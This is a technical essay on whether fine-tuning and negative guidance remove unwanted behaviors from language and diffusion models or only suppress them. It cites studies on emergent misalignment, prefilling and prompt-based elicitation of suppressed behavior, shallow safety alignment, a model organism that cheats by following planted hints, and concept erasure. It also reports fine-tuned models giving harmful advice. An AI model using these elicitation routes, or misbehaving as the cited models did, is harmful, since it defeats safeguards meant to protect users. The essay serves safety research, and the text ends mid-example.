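# Does suppressing a behavior remove it from a generative model, or only change what triggers it?

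## Conditional and unconditional behavior, and what removal would mean

Generative models learn from large collections of text or images and then produce new text or images of the same kind. Developers often find that a trained model does something unwanted, such as giving harmful advice, cheating on a task or drawing a copyrighted character. They usually respond with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or guidance, which steers the model while it generates. They then run the model on test prompts and count how often the behavior appears. A low count shows that the behavior has become rare on those prompts, but the model may still produce it on others.

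In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a case where further training suppressed a behavior without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on programming answers that contained security holes, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might do to repair the fault, and sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. None of the answers counted as misaligned, which in this literature means harmful, deceptive or anti-human. But the model gave misaligned answers again when they added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to format every answer as a Python string.

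The fault in that experiment is an instance of emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained vulnerabilities without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before the training. For instance, it suggested that a bored user try expired medications. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. Models trained on secure code showed nothing similar, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, so the team suspects that the assistant's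 apparent intent in the examples matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as uneven across test questions. Emergent misalignment is a convenient test bed because researchers know exactly which examples introduced the behavior and still have the original model.

Two explanations fit the GPT-4.1 result. The repair may have removed the misbehavior for nearly all inputs and left a little of it for a few. Or it may have left the behavior intact and mostly changed the conditions that trigger it. The same question arises for image generators that no longer draw a named concept. Telling the explanations apart requires specifying exactly what a model generates and for which inputs.

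### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication, as Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

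The bar means "given". If the three factors of a three-token text are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model assigns the text a probability of 0.09. A program generates text by drawing one token, appending it to the sequence and repeating.

A prompt's tokens are already fixed, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the reply tokens before it. Without a prompt, the model usually starts from a special start-of-text token, and each later token depends on the tokens it has already sampled. The result is a sample from the model's unconditional distribution, also called the prior.

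Developers shape these probabilities in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text (about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models, according to Baptista and colleagues) produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It can use supervised examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for those that score better. A chat template formats conversations for the model, using fixed tokens to mark whose turn it is and where the assistant's reply begins.

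An assistant model still only continues text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, explains that if a programmer leaves out the tokens that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The guide also compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different marker tokens. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. An assistant's trained behavior therefore already depends on a condition, the template, which ordinary tests supply.

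*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, teaching the Assistant to stop doing something need not change the other characters. This is a hypothesis, though a fair amount of evidence supports it, and it does not predict how much of a given behavior would survive.

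### Three different rates

A model has no single rate of misbehavior until someone specifies a mix of inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make this explicit: fix a distribution over inputs, draw one, run the model, and ask how probable it is that the output has the property in question. Grouping the inputs into contexts gives a sum:

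P(behavior) = Σ p(context) × p(behavior | context)

The *default rate*, which the eight-question test estimates, is how often the behavior appears on ordinary prompts with no special cue. The *triggered rate* is how often it appears when the prompt carries a particular cue, such as the instruction to answer as a Python string. The *unconditional rate* is how often it appears in text the model generates without a prompt, so the weights in the sum are the model's own probabilities.

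None of these rates determines the others. A model with a default rate of zero can have any triggered rate. A cue that the model would almost never write by itself can have a triggered rate of 100% and still add almost nothing to the unconditional rate, so unprompted sampling can miss a trigger just as a chat test can.

The literature uses the word "unconditional" inconsistently. Dubiński and colleagues use "unconditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears without contextual cues. In the terms above, this is a default rate, because their tests always supply a question. *Copy Is All You Need* (2023), a paper on text generation, uses the word even more loosely, counting the continuation of a given prefix as unconditional. The documentation of *XLM* (2025), a software package for language models that need not write from left to right, uses the strict sense, in which generation starts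 from an empty sequence.

### A toy example

Suppose a hypothetical model shows an unwanted behavior 20% of the time in each of three kinds of context, one of which is chat. After training on chat, the rate falls to zero in chat, but it stays at 20% in the other two.

| Context | Share of inputs | Rate before | Rate after | Contribution to the overall rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95% | 20% | 0% | 0 points |
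| Other documents | 4% | 20% | 20% | 0.8 points |
| Prompts resembling the bad training data | 1% | 20% | 20% | 0.2 points |
| All contexts | 100% | 20% | 1% | 1.0 point |

The overall rate has fallen from 20% to 1%, which is a real improvement, and the rate on the chat test is zero. But the rate on prompts that resemble the bad training data has not changed.

If the shares describe what the model writes unprompted, the 1% is its unconditional rate. If they describe a product's traffic, it is the rate users encounter. If the same model is then moved into a coding tool where half the prompts are ordinary chat and half resemble the bad data, the overall rate becomes 10%, even though the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have not changed. Wu and Hilton argue that rare inputs matter partly because a shift in the input distribution can make them common, especially when an adversary chooses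 the shift.

Sampling from the whole mix would help the tester here, but more chat samples would not, because the true rate in chat is zero. A test of 800 samples from the whole mix would produce eight cases on average. Only 1.6 of those would come from prompts that resemble the bad data, and about one test in five would produce no cases from such prompts.

In practice the tester observes a count of zero in chat, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* presents 3/n as the upper 95% limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has shown. Zero cases in 800 samples therefore still allow a rate of about 0.4%. In the toy example, that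 much misbehavior in chat would raise the overall rate from 1% to nearly 1.4%. For each of the eight questions, with 100 samples, the limit is 3%. These limits hold only for the questions the tester asked, in the format the tester used.

Sampling gets less reliable as the behavior gets rarer. Wu and Hilton point out that when the true probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the count is almost always zero and can't distinguish one chance in ten billion from something far smaller. They tried alternatives on transformers (the standard network design for language models) with one, two and four layers, for outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling tended to do best. It draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the behavior is more common, then reweights each draw to correct for the change. However, it has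 to find inputs that produce the behavior. Testing a model with a suspected trigger is an informal version of the same idea, and it fails for the same reason if nobody guesses the trigger.

### Suppression and removal

*Suppression* means making a behavior rarer on a tested set of prompts, whatever happens on other prompts. The repair of GPT-4.1 was a successful suppression in this sense. *Removal* means making the behavior no easier to bring out, by any input or by light retraining, than it would be in a model that never learned it.

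Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen material, makes a similar distinction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and treats these as separate goals that need different methods. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods the same way. Suppression methods can act on the input, the model's internal state or its output scores. The survey describes them as the more pragmatic choice because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

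*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a small artificial network can stop producing an output while keeping the computation behind it. The network ends in a ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative input, so a suppressed output can be zero while a useful score remains below zero. Restoring a single constant, the bias, to its earlier value partly exposes that score. This can fail if the network's internal representation was also free to change during training. The experiment covers one known feature in a very small model, and it is still unknown whether language models follow the same dynamics.

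Removal is defined by comparison with a model that never learned the behavior, and such a model can be hard to obtain. For unwanted training data, the usual "gold standard" is to retrain from scratch without the data, which Bogen and colleagues describe as often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Retraining may also fail to prevent the behavior, because generative models generalize beyond their examples. A model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman, for example, might still draw something that resembles him.

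A model may show some of a behavior before anyone trains it to, so the baseline for judging removal need not be zero. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. Theirs cheats on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong option. They took the questions that a model answered correctly without the hint and counted how many of its answers switched to the planted option when the hint was added. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switched on 26.1% of them before any training to cheat and on 70.3% afterwards. Fine-tuning on correct worked answers then reduced the rate to 5.9%, well below that of the original model. But this rate doesn't measure how readily the cheating would come back, so He and colleagues also score each method on how well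 the suppression lasts under further training and how much general ability the model keeps.

A suppressed behavior that returns during retraining may have been learned again from scratch. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave. The return is evidence that the behavior survived suppression only if it comes back more easily than it would arise in a model that never had it. When researchers added the behavior themselves, they can use the model from before the addition for this comparison. For a behavior learned in pretraining, someone would have to pretrain a second model without it, which is usually too expensive.

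Removal is a claim about every input and every light retraining, so no finite set of tests can establish it, though one good counterexample can refute it. Even a very low rate of the behavior is enough. Dubiński and colleagues found that after training on the same 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the coding instruction. A developer might accept that rate for many purposes, but the GPT-4o that had never seen the insecure code scored 0%, so by the definition above the behavior was still there.

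## Why training on prompts can leave the rest of the distribution unchanged

The toy example assumed that training on chat removes a behavior there and leaves it at 20% everywhere else. The math of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common training method, shows when this can happen.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two texts people prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that score highly. If the language model were trained only to maximize this score, the ideal model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. To prevent it, developers also penalize the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this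 stage of training.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, training maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x. E is the average over replies sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same replies, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

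Both terms are averages over the same replies, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β × E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The product π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values for all possible replies need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), turns it into one:

π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π∗). Training can't change the first term, and the second is largest when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian updating.

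Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π∗ as the posterior. A small β corresponds to strong evidence. On this reading, training reweights replies that the reference model could already produce.

Suppose the reference model gives a bad reply 30% of the time, and a good reply earns 1 point more than a bad one. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a bad reply by exp(−10), or about 0.000045, which lowers its probability from 30% to about 0.002%. A tester would need about 150,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad reply at least once. With β = 1, bad replies would still appear about 14% of the time. The probability stays above zero for any finite reward gap.

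Korbak and colleagues describe a hard filter, a target distribution that keeps the reference probabilities for acceptable texts and gives probability zero to any text that contains, say, a curse word. Discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again produces this distribution. But if someone else writes the curse word into the start of the reply, the probability of each possible continuation is zero divided by zero, so even this target doesn't define what comes next.

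The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and the full training objective averages J over the training prompts. Behavior on any other prompt doesn't affect the objective. If training could adjust the model's behavior on each prompt separately, its behavior on the untrained prompts, which usually include the empty prompt, would stay the same. Korbak and colleagues write their formula for whole texts with no prompt. Training that way would reweight the unconditional distribution itself, so the restriction comes from training on prompts.

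Actual training only approximates π∗. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the network's weights that matches it exactly. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, can depart from the optimum in another way. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains that such losses specify only how the likelihoods of the two replies should differ. The loss can therefore fall while the rejected reply becomes more likely, if the preferred reply's likelihood rises more.

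### After a partly written reply

The same formula has a consequence for replies that someone else has begun. Split the reply into an opening a and a continuation c. The optimum's distribution over continuations is

π∗(c | x, a) = π_ref(c | x, a) exp(r(x, a, c)/β) / Σ π_ref(c′ | x, a) exp(r(x, a, c′)/β)

where the sum runs over all continuations c′. If every continuation of a bad opening earns the same reward, the exponential is a constant and cancels. What remains is π_ref(c | x, a), the reference model's own distribution.

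In the numerical example, suppose all the bad replies and none of the good ones begin with "Sure, here is how", and every reply with that opening earns the same low reward. When the optimal policy writes a reply from the start, it produces the bad behavior 0.002% of the time. After that opening, it continues exactly as the reference model would. Training has reduced only the probability of the opening, so prefilling (writing those first tokens for the model) bypasses the reduction.

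This depends heavily on the reward being equal. Suppose instead that the reference model refuses 1% of the time after the bad opening, and that this recovery earns the full extra point. The optimum multiplies the odds of recovery by about 22,000, so it would recover 99.6% of the time. A KL penalty therefore does not by itself make a model vulnerable to prefilling. But training has to find the optimum from sampled replies, and a model that has almost stopped writing the bad opening produces few samples to learn recovery from.

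### The mixture argument

A long prompt may bring back a suppressed behavior without anyone touching the reply. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, model a language model as a weighted mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

The components might correspond to different sources of training text. The weight α is the share of the bad component before any prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the bad component as

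α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose α is 0.0001 and each sentence of the prompt is five times as likely under the bad component. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad component by five.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 8 | 39 | 97.5% |

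Making the bad component a hundred times rarer would cost an attacker fewer than three extra sentences.

Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They score behavior from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that sentences from the bad component favor it over the good one by at least d on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Then some prompt of about

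(1/d) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. For the numbers in the table and ε = 0.1, that is about eight sentences. The theorem needs only that α is above zero, which is how the KL-regularized optimum leaves any reply the reference model could give.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a true bad component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in. When they fed the original model sentences sampled from the copy, it began to behave like the copy after about three, close to the number they had estimated from the theory. Their rough estimates for α, the bad component's weight, run from about one in 66 million down to one in ten trillion, so a few sentences can bring out even an extremely rare component. The estimated d, which measures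 how distinguishable the bad component is from the rest, was also about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

One can write any distribution as a mixture, so splitting it into components assumes little. The stronger assumptions are that the bad component stays bad after every prompt, and that new sentences keep providing evidence to distinguish the two components, however long the prompt grows. Six near-copies of one sentence would probably not supply six separate factors of five. Wolf and colleagues show that the result also holds under a weaker version of the second assumption, in which the difference fades slowly. Their guarantee covers only the model's next sentence, not a long reply.

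The argument also takes the trained model as given, so it doesn't establish that training changed only the bad component's weight and not its content. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024). They trained small language models on sequences from five artificial random processes, then fine-tuned them on sequences from only one of them. They then put more and more examples of one of the other, disfavored processes into the prompt and fitted the model's predictions to a Bayesian formula, which has separate terms for the weight of each process and for how well the model predicts it. A little supervised fine-tuning changed mostly the weights, and larger models needed more of it before the disfavored processes stopped coming back. DPO changed more of what the models had learned, including about the favored process.

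Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version initially put less weight on unsafe behaviors, but it still produced them when the prompt contained enough examples. This fits the mixture picture, though other formulas fitted the learning curves about as well, and the team does not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

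Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average as it adds its own predicted data points to the prompt. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this condition, and that their uncertainty does not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. This result is a reason not to treat the table as a forecast for a real model. It is a weaker objection to the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, because the theorem's components can be any distributions over text, including ones where order matters.

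### Why training concentrates on early tokens

The prefix argument describes an ideal optimum, but researchers have observed something similar in trained models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training can change a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Several groups have since looked for the cause in the gradient, the signal that determines how each training step changes the weights.

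Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, measured the KL divergence between aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 near the twentieth token. They attribute the decline to a gradient that weakens along the reply, because early tokens influence every later prediction while late tokens affect little beyond themselves. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it is the divergence rather than measured gradients. They also counted tokens to which the base model still gave a higher probability than the aligned model did. The most frequent were punctuation and formatting, so similarity to the base model late in the reply does not necessarily mean that harmful content survives there.

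*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a more exact account by analyzing the KL-regularized objective with harm as a negative reward. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first t tokens. Young proves that the harm gradient at position t depends on the covariance between hₜ and the score function, which is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen token more likely. If all possible next tokens lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the gradient.

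Suppose a model begins 30% of its replies with "Sure" and the rest with "Sorry", and that the "Sure" replies are always harmful and the "Sorry" replies never are. The first token moves expected harm from 0.3 to either 1 or 0, so it can receive a strong gradient. After "Sure", expected harm stays at 1, so later tokens receive no gradient. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the harm horizon. When harm is nearly settled, the gradient is small rather than zero, and the square root of the remaining variation in hₜ limits its size.

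This result is the training-time counterpart of the prefix result and depends on the same condition. If a model sometimes starts with "Sure" and then declines, the first word doesn't settle whether the response will be harmful, so later tokens do receive a gradient. Young proposes creating this gradient deliberately by adding a penalty whenever the model fails to recover from a harmful opening. The work is theoretical and includes no measurements on trained models.

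Supervised fine-tuning on written refusals doesn't reward the reply as a whole, so it needs a different explanation. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that a base model can already complete a refusal once the refusal has begun. Fine-tuning raises the score of each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so at p = 0.99 the increase is only 1% of its maximum. If late refusal tokens are that predictable, nearly all the learning happens at the start. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

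The paper's proof assumes that late tokens are almost certain. In its measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 256 harmful instructions, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The measurements support the weaker claim that the model learns less from later tokens. The theorem also assumes a limit on how far the weights move in total, so it does not cover arbitrarily long or aggressive training.

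Training seems to change a model most near the point where it decides whether to help, wherever that point falls in the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request in writing before it decides. The divergence caused by this training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision and fades afterwards. This fits Young's analysis better than it fits the idea that early tokens are special in themselves.

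Other training methods produce changes that extend further into a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training lowered the log-probability of tokens at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe replies by an average of 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with a staged order. In natural logarithms, those reductions make a typical token in these replies about 27 times and 8,100 times less likely, so even the baseline's effect extended past the opening. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and finds that divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts but low on general ones. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings, and does not show that post-training changes only style.

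### What shared weights change

The formulas above treat each prompt, and often each position, as if training could adjust it alone. A real network uses the same weights for all of them. After a small training step of size η, the log-probability of a reply y′ to some other prompt x′ changes by approximately

η × g(x′, y′) · g_train

where g(x′, y′) is the direction in weight space that raises that reply's log-probability, g_train is the direction of the training step, and the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree. For a bad reply, a negative product means that the suppression spreads to the new prompt, and a positive one means that training makes the behavior more likely there. Suppression stays local only if the product is close to zero, which nothing in the KL-regularized objective guarantees.

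Training on some prompts does sometimes change behavior on others, as in emergent misalignment. The repair of GPT-4.1 also spread from ordinary conversations to the test questions, though not to prompts with the Python-string instruction. The formulas show only what training permits, so how far a particular suppression spreads can be found only by experiment.

Young extends the gradient analysis to shared weights and finds that late positions can change even when they receive no harm gradient of their own, because updates meant for early tokens also affect them. These incidental changes are uncorrelated with harm past the harm horizon, because the analysis assumes that harm is already settled by then. This need not hold where a late refusal could still make the reply safe. Young also warns that a model may be deeply aligned on its training prompts but only shallowly aligned on new ones.

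Researchers can test this analysis by comparing an aligned model with its base model after a harmful opening. The two models' probabilities should differ, but the aligned model should be hardly more likely to return to a harmless reply. A large divergence late in the reply would therefore be evidence of deeper suppression only if the chance of such a return had also risen.

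## Negative guidance and concept erasure in diffusion models

At each step of generating an image, a text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion normally computes one prediction for the user's prompt and another for an empty prompt. The empty-prompt prediction comes from the model's unconditional distribution, or prior, which assistant products rarely sample from when they use language models. Ordinary prompting combines the two predictions, and so do several of the main suppression methods, so we can write down what a suppression method does to a diffusion model's prior.

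### Denoising and guidance

To train a diffusion model, a program takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

The constant aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so xₜ ranges from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ, t and a text prompt c, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise and repeats, often for 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the last latent into pixels.

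The predicted noise, multiplied by −1/√(1 − aₜ), estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. A network that predicts noise well therefore defines a probability distribution over images, although the probability of any one image is hard to compute.

Developers train the same network with and without captions, so it can make a prompted prediction, ε(x, c), and an empty-prompt prediction, ε(x). Sampling with ε(x) alone draws from the unconditional distribution p(x). Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the two:

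ε̂ = ε(x) + λ [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

At λ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at λ = 1 the sampler uses the prompted prediction as it is. Users usually choose a larger value, such as 7.5, to make the image follow the prompt more closely. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, explain the formula with Bayes' rule. The difference in brackets corresponds to the gradient of log p(c | x), where p(c | x) measures how well the prompt fits the image. Guidance therefore aims at a density proportional to

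p(x) × p(c | x)^λ

This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the unprompted model as the reference, log p(c | x) as the reward and λ in place of 1/β. The match is only approximate unless λ is 0 or 1, because raising a distribution to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first.

### Steering away while sampling

Stable Diffusion handles negation badly. Koulischer and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache", which almost always produces a mustache. Users get around this by typing "a mustache" into a second field, the negative prompt. The sampler then applies guidance with the sign reversed, which is called negative guidance:

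ε̂ = ε(x) − λ [ε(x, c₋) − ε(x)]

Here c₋ is the unwanted concept, and the implied density is p(x) / p(c₋ | x)^λ. Since users normally want a picture of something, *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompted prediction ε(x, c) as the formula's first term. According to *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024), a standard implementation instead replaces the empty prompt with the negative prompt throughout the ordinary guidance formula, so the empty-prompt prediction is not used.

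All these versions leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the extra term and generate the concept as before. Negative guidance even depends on the model still representing the concept, because ε(x, c₋) is the model's prediction of what the unwanted thing would look like.

With a fixed λ, the density p(x) / p(c₋ | x)^λ also favors images that are as unlike the concept as possible, when the user only wants the concept to be absent. At λ = 1, an image with a fit of 0.0001 gets 100 times the weight of an equally probable image with a fit of 0.01, although neither is likely to show the concept. If the fit drops to zero over a whole region, the weights there become infinite and the density may not exist. Koulischer and colleagues tested fixed negative guidance on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, and it failed completely to reproduce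 the target distribution. They caution that the failure may not be as severe in the high-dimensional space of images.

Their alternative, Dynamic Negative Guidance, aims at p(x) × (1 − p(c₋ | x)), which barely changes the probability of images that don't fit the concept. The strength then varies from step to step:

λ(x, t) = λ₀ × p(c₋ | x) / (1 − p(c₋ | x))

A fit of 0.9 gives a strength of 9λ₀, and a fit of 0.01 gives about 0.01λ₀. After every step, the sampler updates its estimate of the fit by checking whether the new noisy image is closer to what the model predicted with the unwanted concept or without it. The team removed one class at a time from models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. In all four classes they report, dynamic guidance distorted the remaining images less than fixed guidance did when the forbidden class was reduced to nearly zero. It also did better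 than Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that applies negative guidance only where the image seems to be developing unsafe content.

The team prompted Stable Diffusion for an English breakfast with "egg" as the negative prompt, and both fixed and dynamic guidance removed the egg. With an unrelated negative prompt about a skyline, fixed guidance still altered the picture, while dynamic guidance left it almost unchanged. The comparison used only five prompts, and no object detector checked whether the unwanted items were gone.

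Choi and colleagues object that the ratio p / (1 − p) becomes unstable as p approaches 1, and that "everything except nudity" is not a coherent class whose probability a model can estimate. Their Concept Removal Guidance, presented at ICML 2026, builds on a different score:

‖ε(x, c) − ε(x)‖² − ‖ε(x, c) − ε(x, c₋)‖²

The score is high when the prompt changes the prediction a great deal and the result lies close to the prediction for the unwanted concept. The sampler subtracts negative guidance only when a running total of this score exceeds a threshold, and in proportion to the excess. This lowered the success rate of adversarial prompts while preserving ordinary images. However, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes weak guidance as failing to neutralize an unsafe concept and aggressive guidance as suppressing harmless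 features.

### Training the steering into the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can switch off anything that happens only at sampling time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by training negative guidance into the model itself. The method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), became a standard example of concept erasure, which means changing a diffusion model's weights so that it no longer draws a named concept.

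ESD needs the concept's name but no images. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and lets the model being edited partly denoise an image with the prompt c. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that half-finished image twice, once with c and once with the empty prompt. A training step moves the edited model's prediction for c toward

ε∗(x) − η [ε∗(x, c) − ε∗(x)]

where the star marks the frozen copy and η sets the strength. The team repeated this for 1,000 steps. If the edited model matched the target exactly, the prompt c would produce images with a density proportional to

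p(x) / p(c | x)^η

with both factors taken from the original model. The paper writes this as the density of the edited model in general, but the loss involves only the edited model's prediction for c. The empty-prompt prediction appears in the target as a fixed reference, and the loss contains no term that would lower the concept's share of p(x).

As with language models, shared weights complicate this. In Stable Diffusion, the cross-attention layers carry information from the prompt into the image. The other layers process the image itself and help form a car, for example, whether or not the prompt mentions one. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the others. When the team erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mainly changed images whose prompts named him, while ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in the style of other artists. The team therefore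 recommends ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear unprompted. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which still uses ESD as a baseline, also describes ESD-x as prompt-specific erasure and ESD-u as global erasure.

ESD-u is more likely to change the prior, because it trains layers that contribute to an image whatever the prompt is. But ESD-x may change it a little too, since the cross-attention layers it trains also process the encoding of an empty prompt.

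Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, each from a separate model, and ran an image classifier on the results. On average, the classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%. For the nine objects that each model was supposed to keep, recognition fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasure reduced recognition of French horns from 99.6% to 0.4%, but recognition of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and some of the churches had lost only their crosses.

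For nudity, the team used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the original model, 134 from the ESD-u model, and 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had retrained it on data filtered to exclude explicit pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the nearest available substitute for a model that never learned the concept, and ESD did better on these prompts. However, the filter evidently let some explicit material through, and the two versions of Stable Diffusion differ in other ways. As with the cheating model of He and colleagues, a low rate on the test prompts doesn't measure how easily the behavior comes back.

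Raising η made the erasure more thorough but also reduced accuracy on ordinary objects more. At η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

The paper claims that the method removes concepts permanently, and that users cannot circumvent it even with access to the weights. This is true in the sense that there is no longer a filter or an extra term to delete, but the density formula gives a reason to doubt that the concept is gone from the weights.

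### A two-outcome example

Suppose that 10% of unprompted images show dogs, and that the prompt "dog" fits an image of a dog with probability 0.9 and any other image with probability 0.01. Before erasure, prompting at λ = 1 gives dog images a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and other images 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so 91% of the prompted images show dogs.

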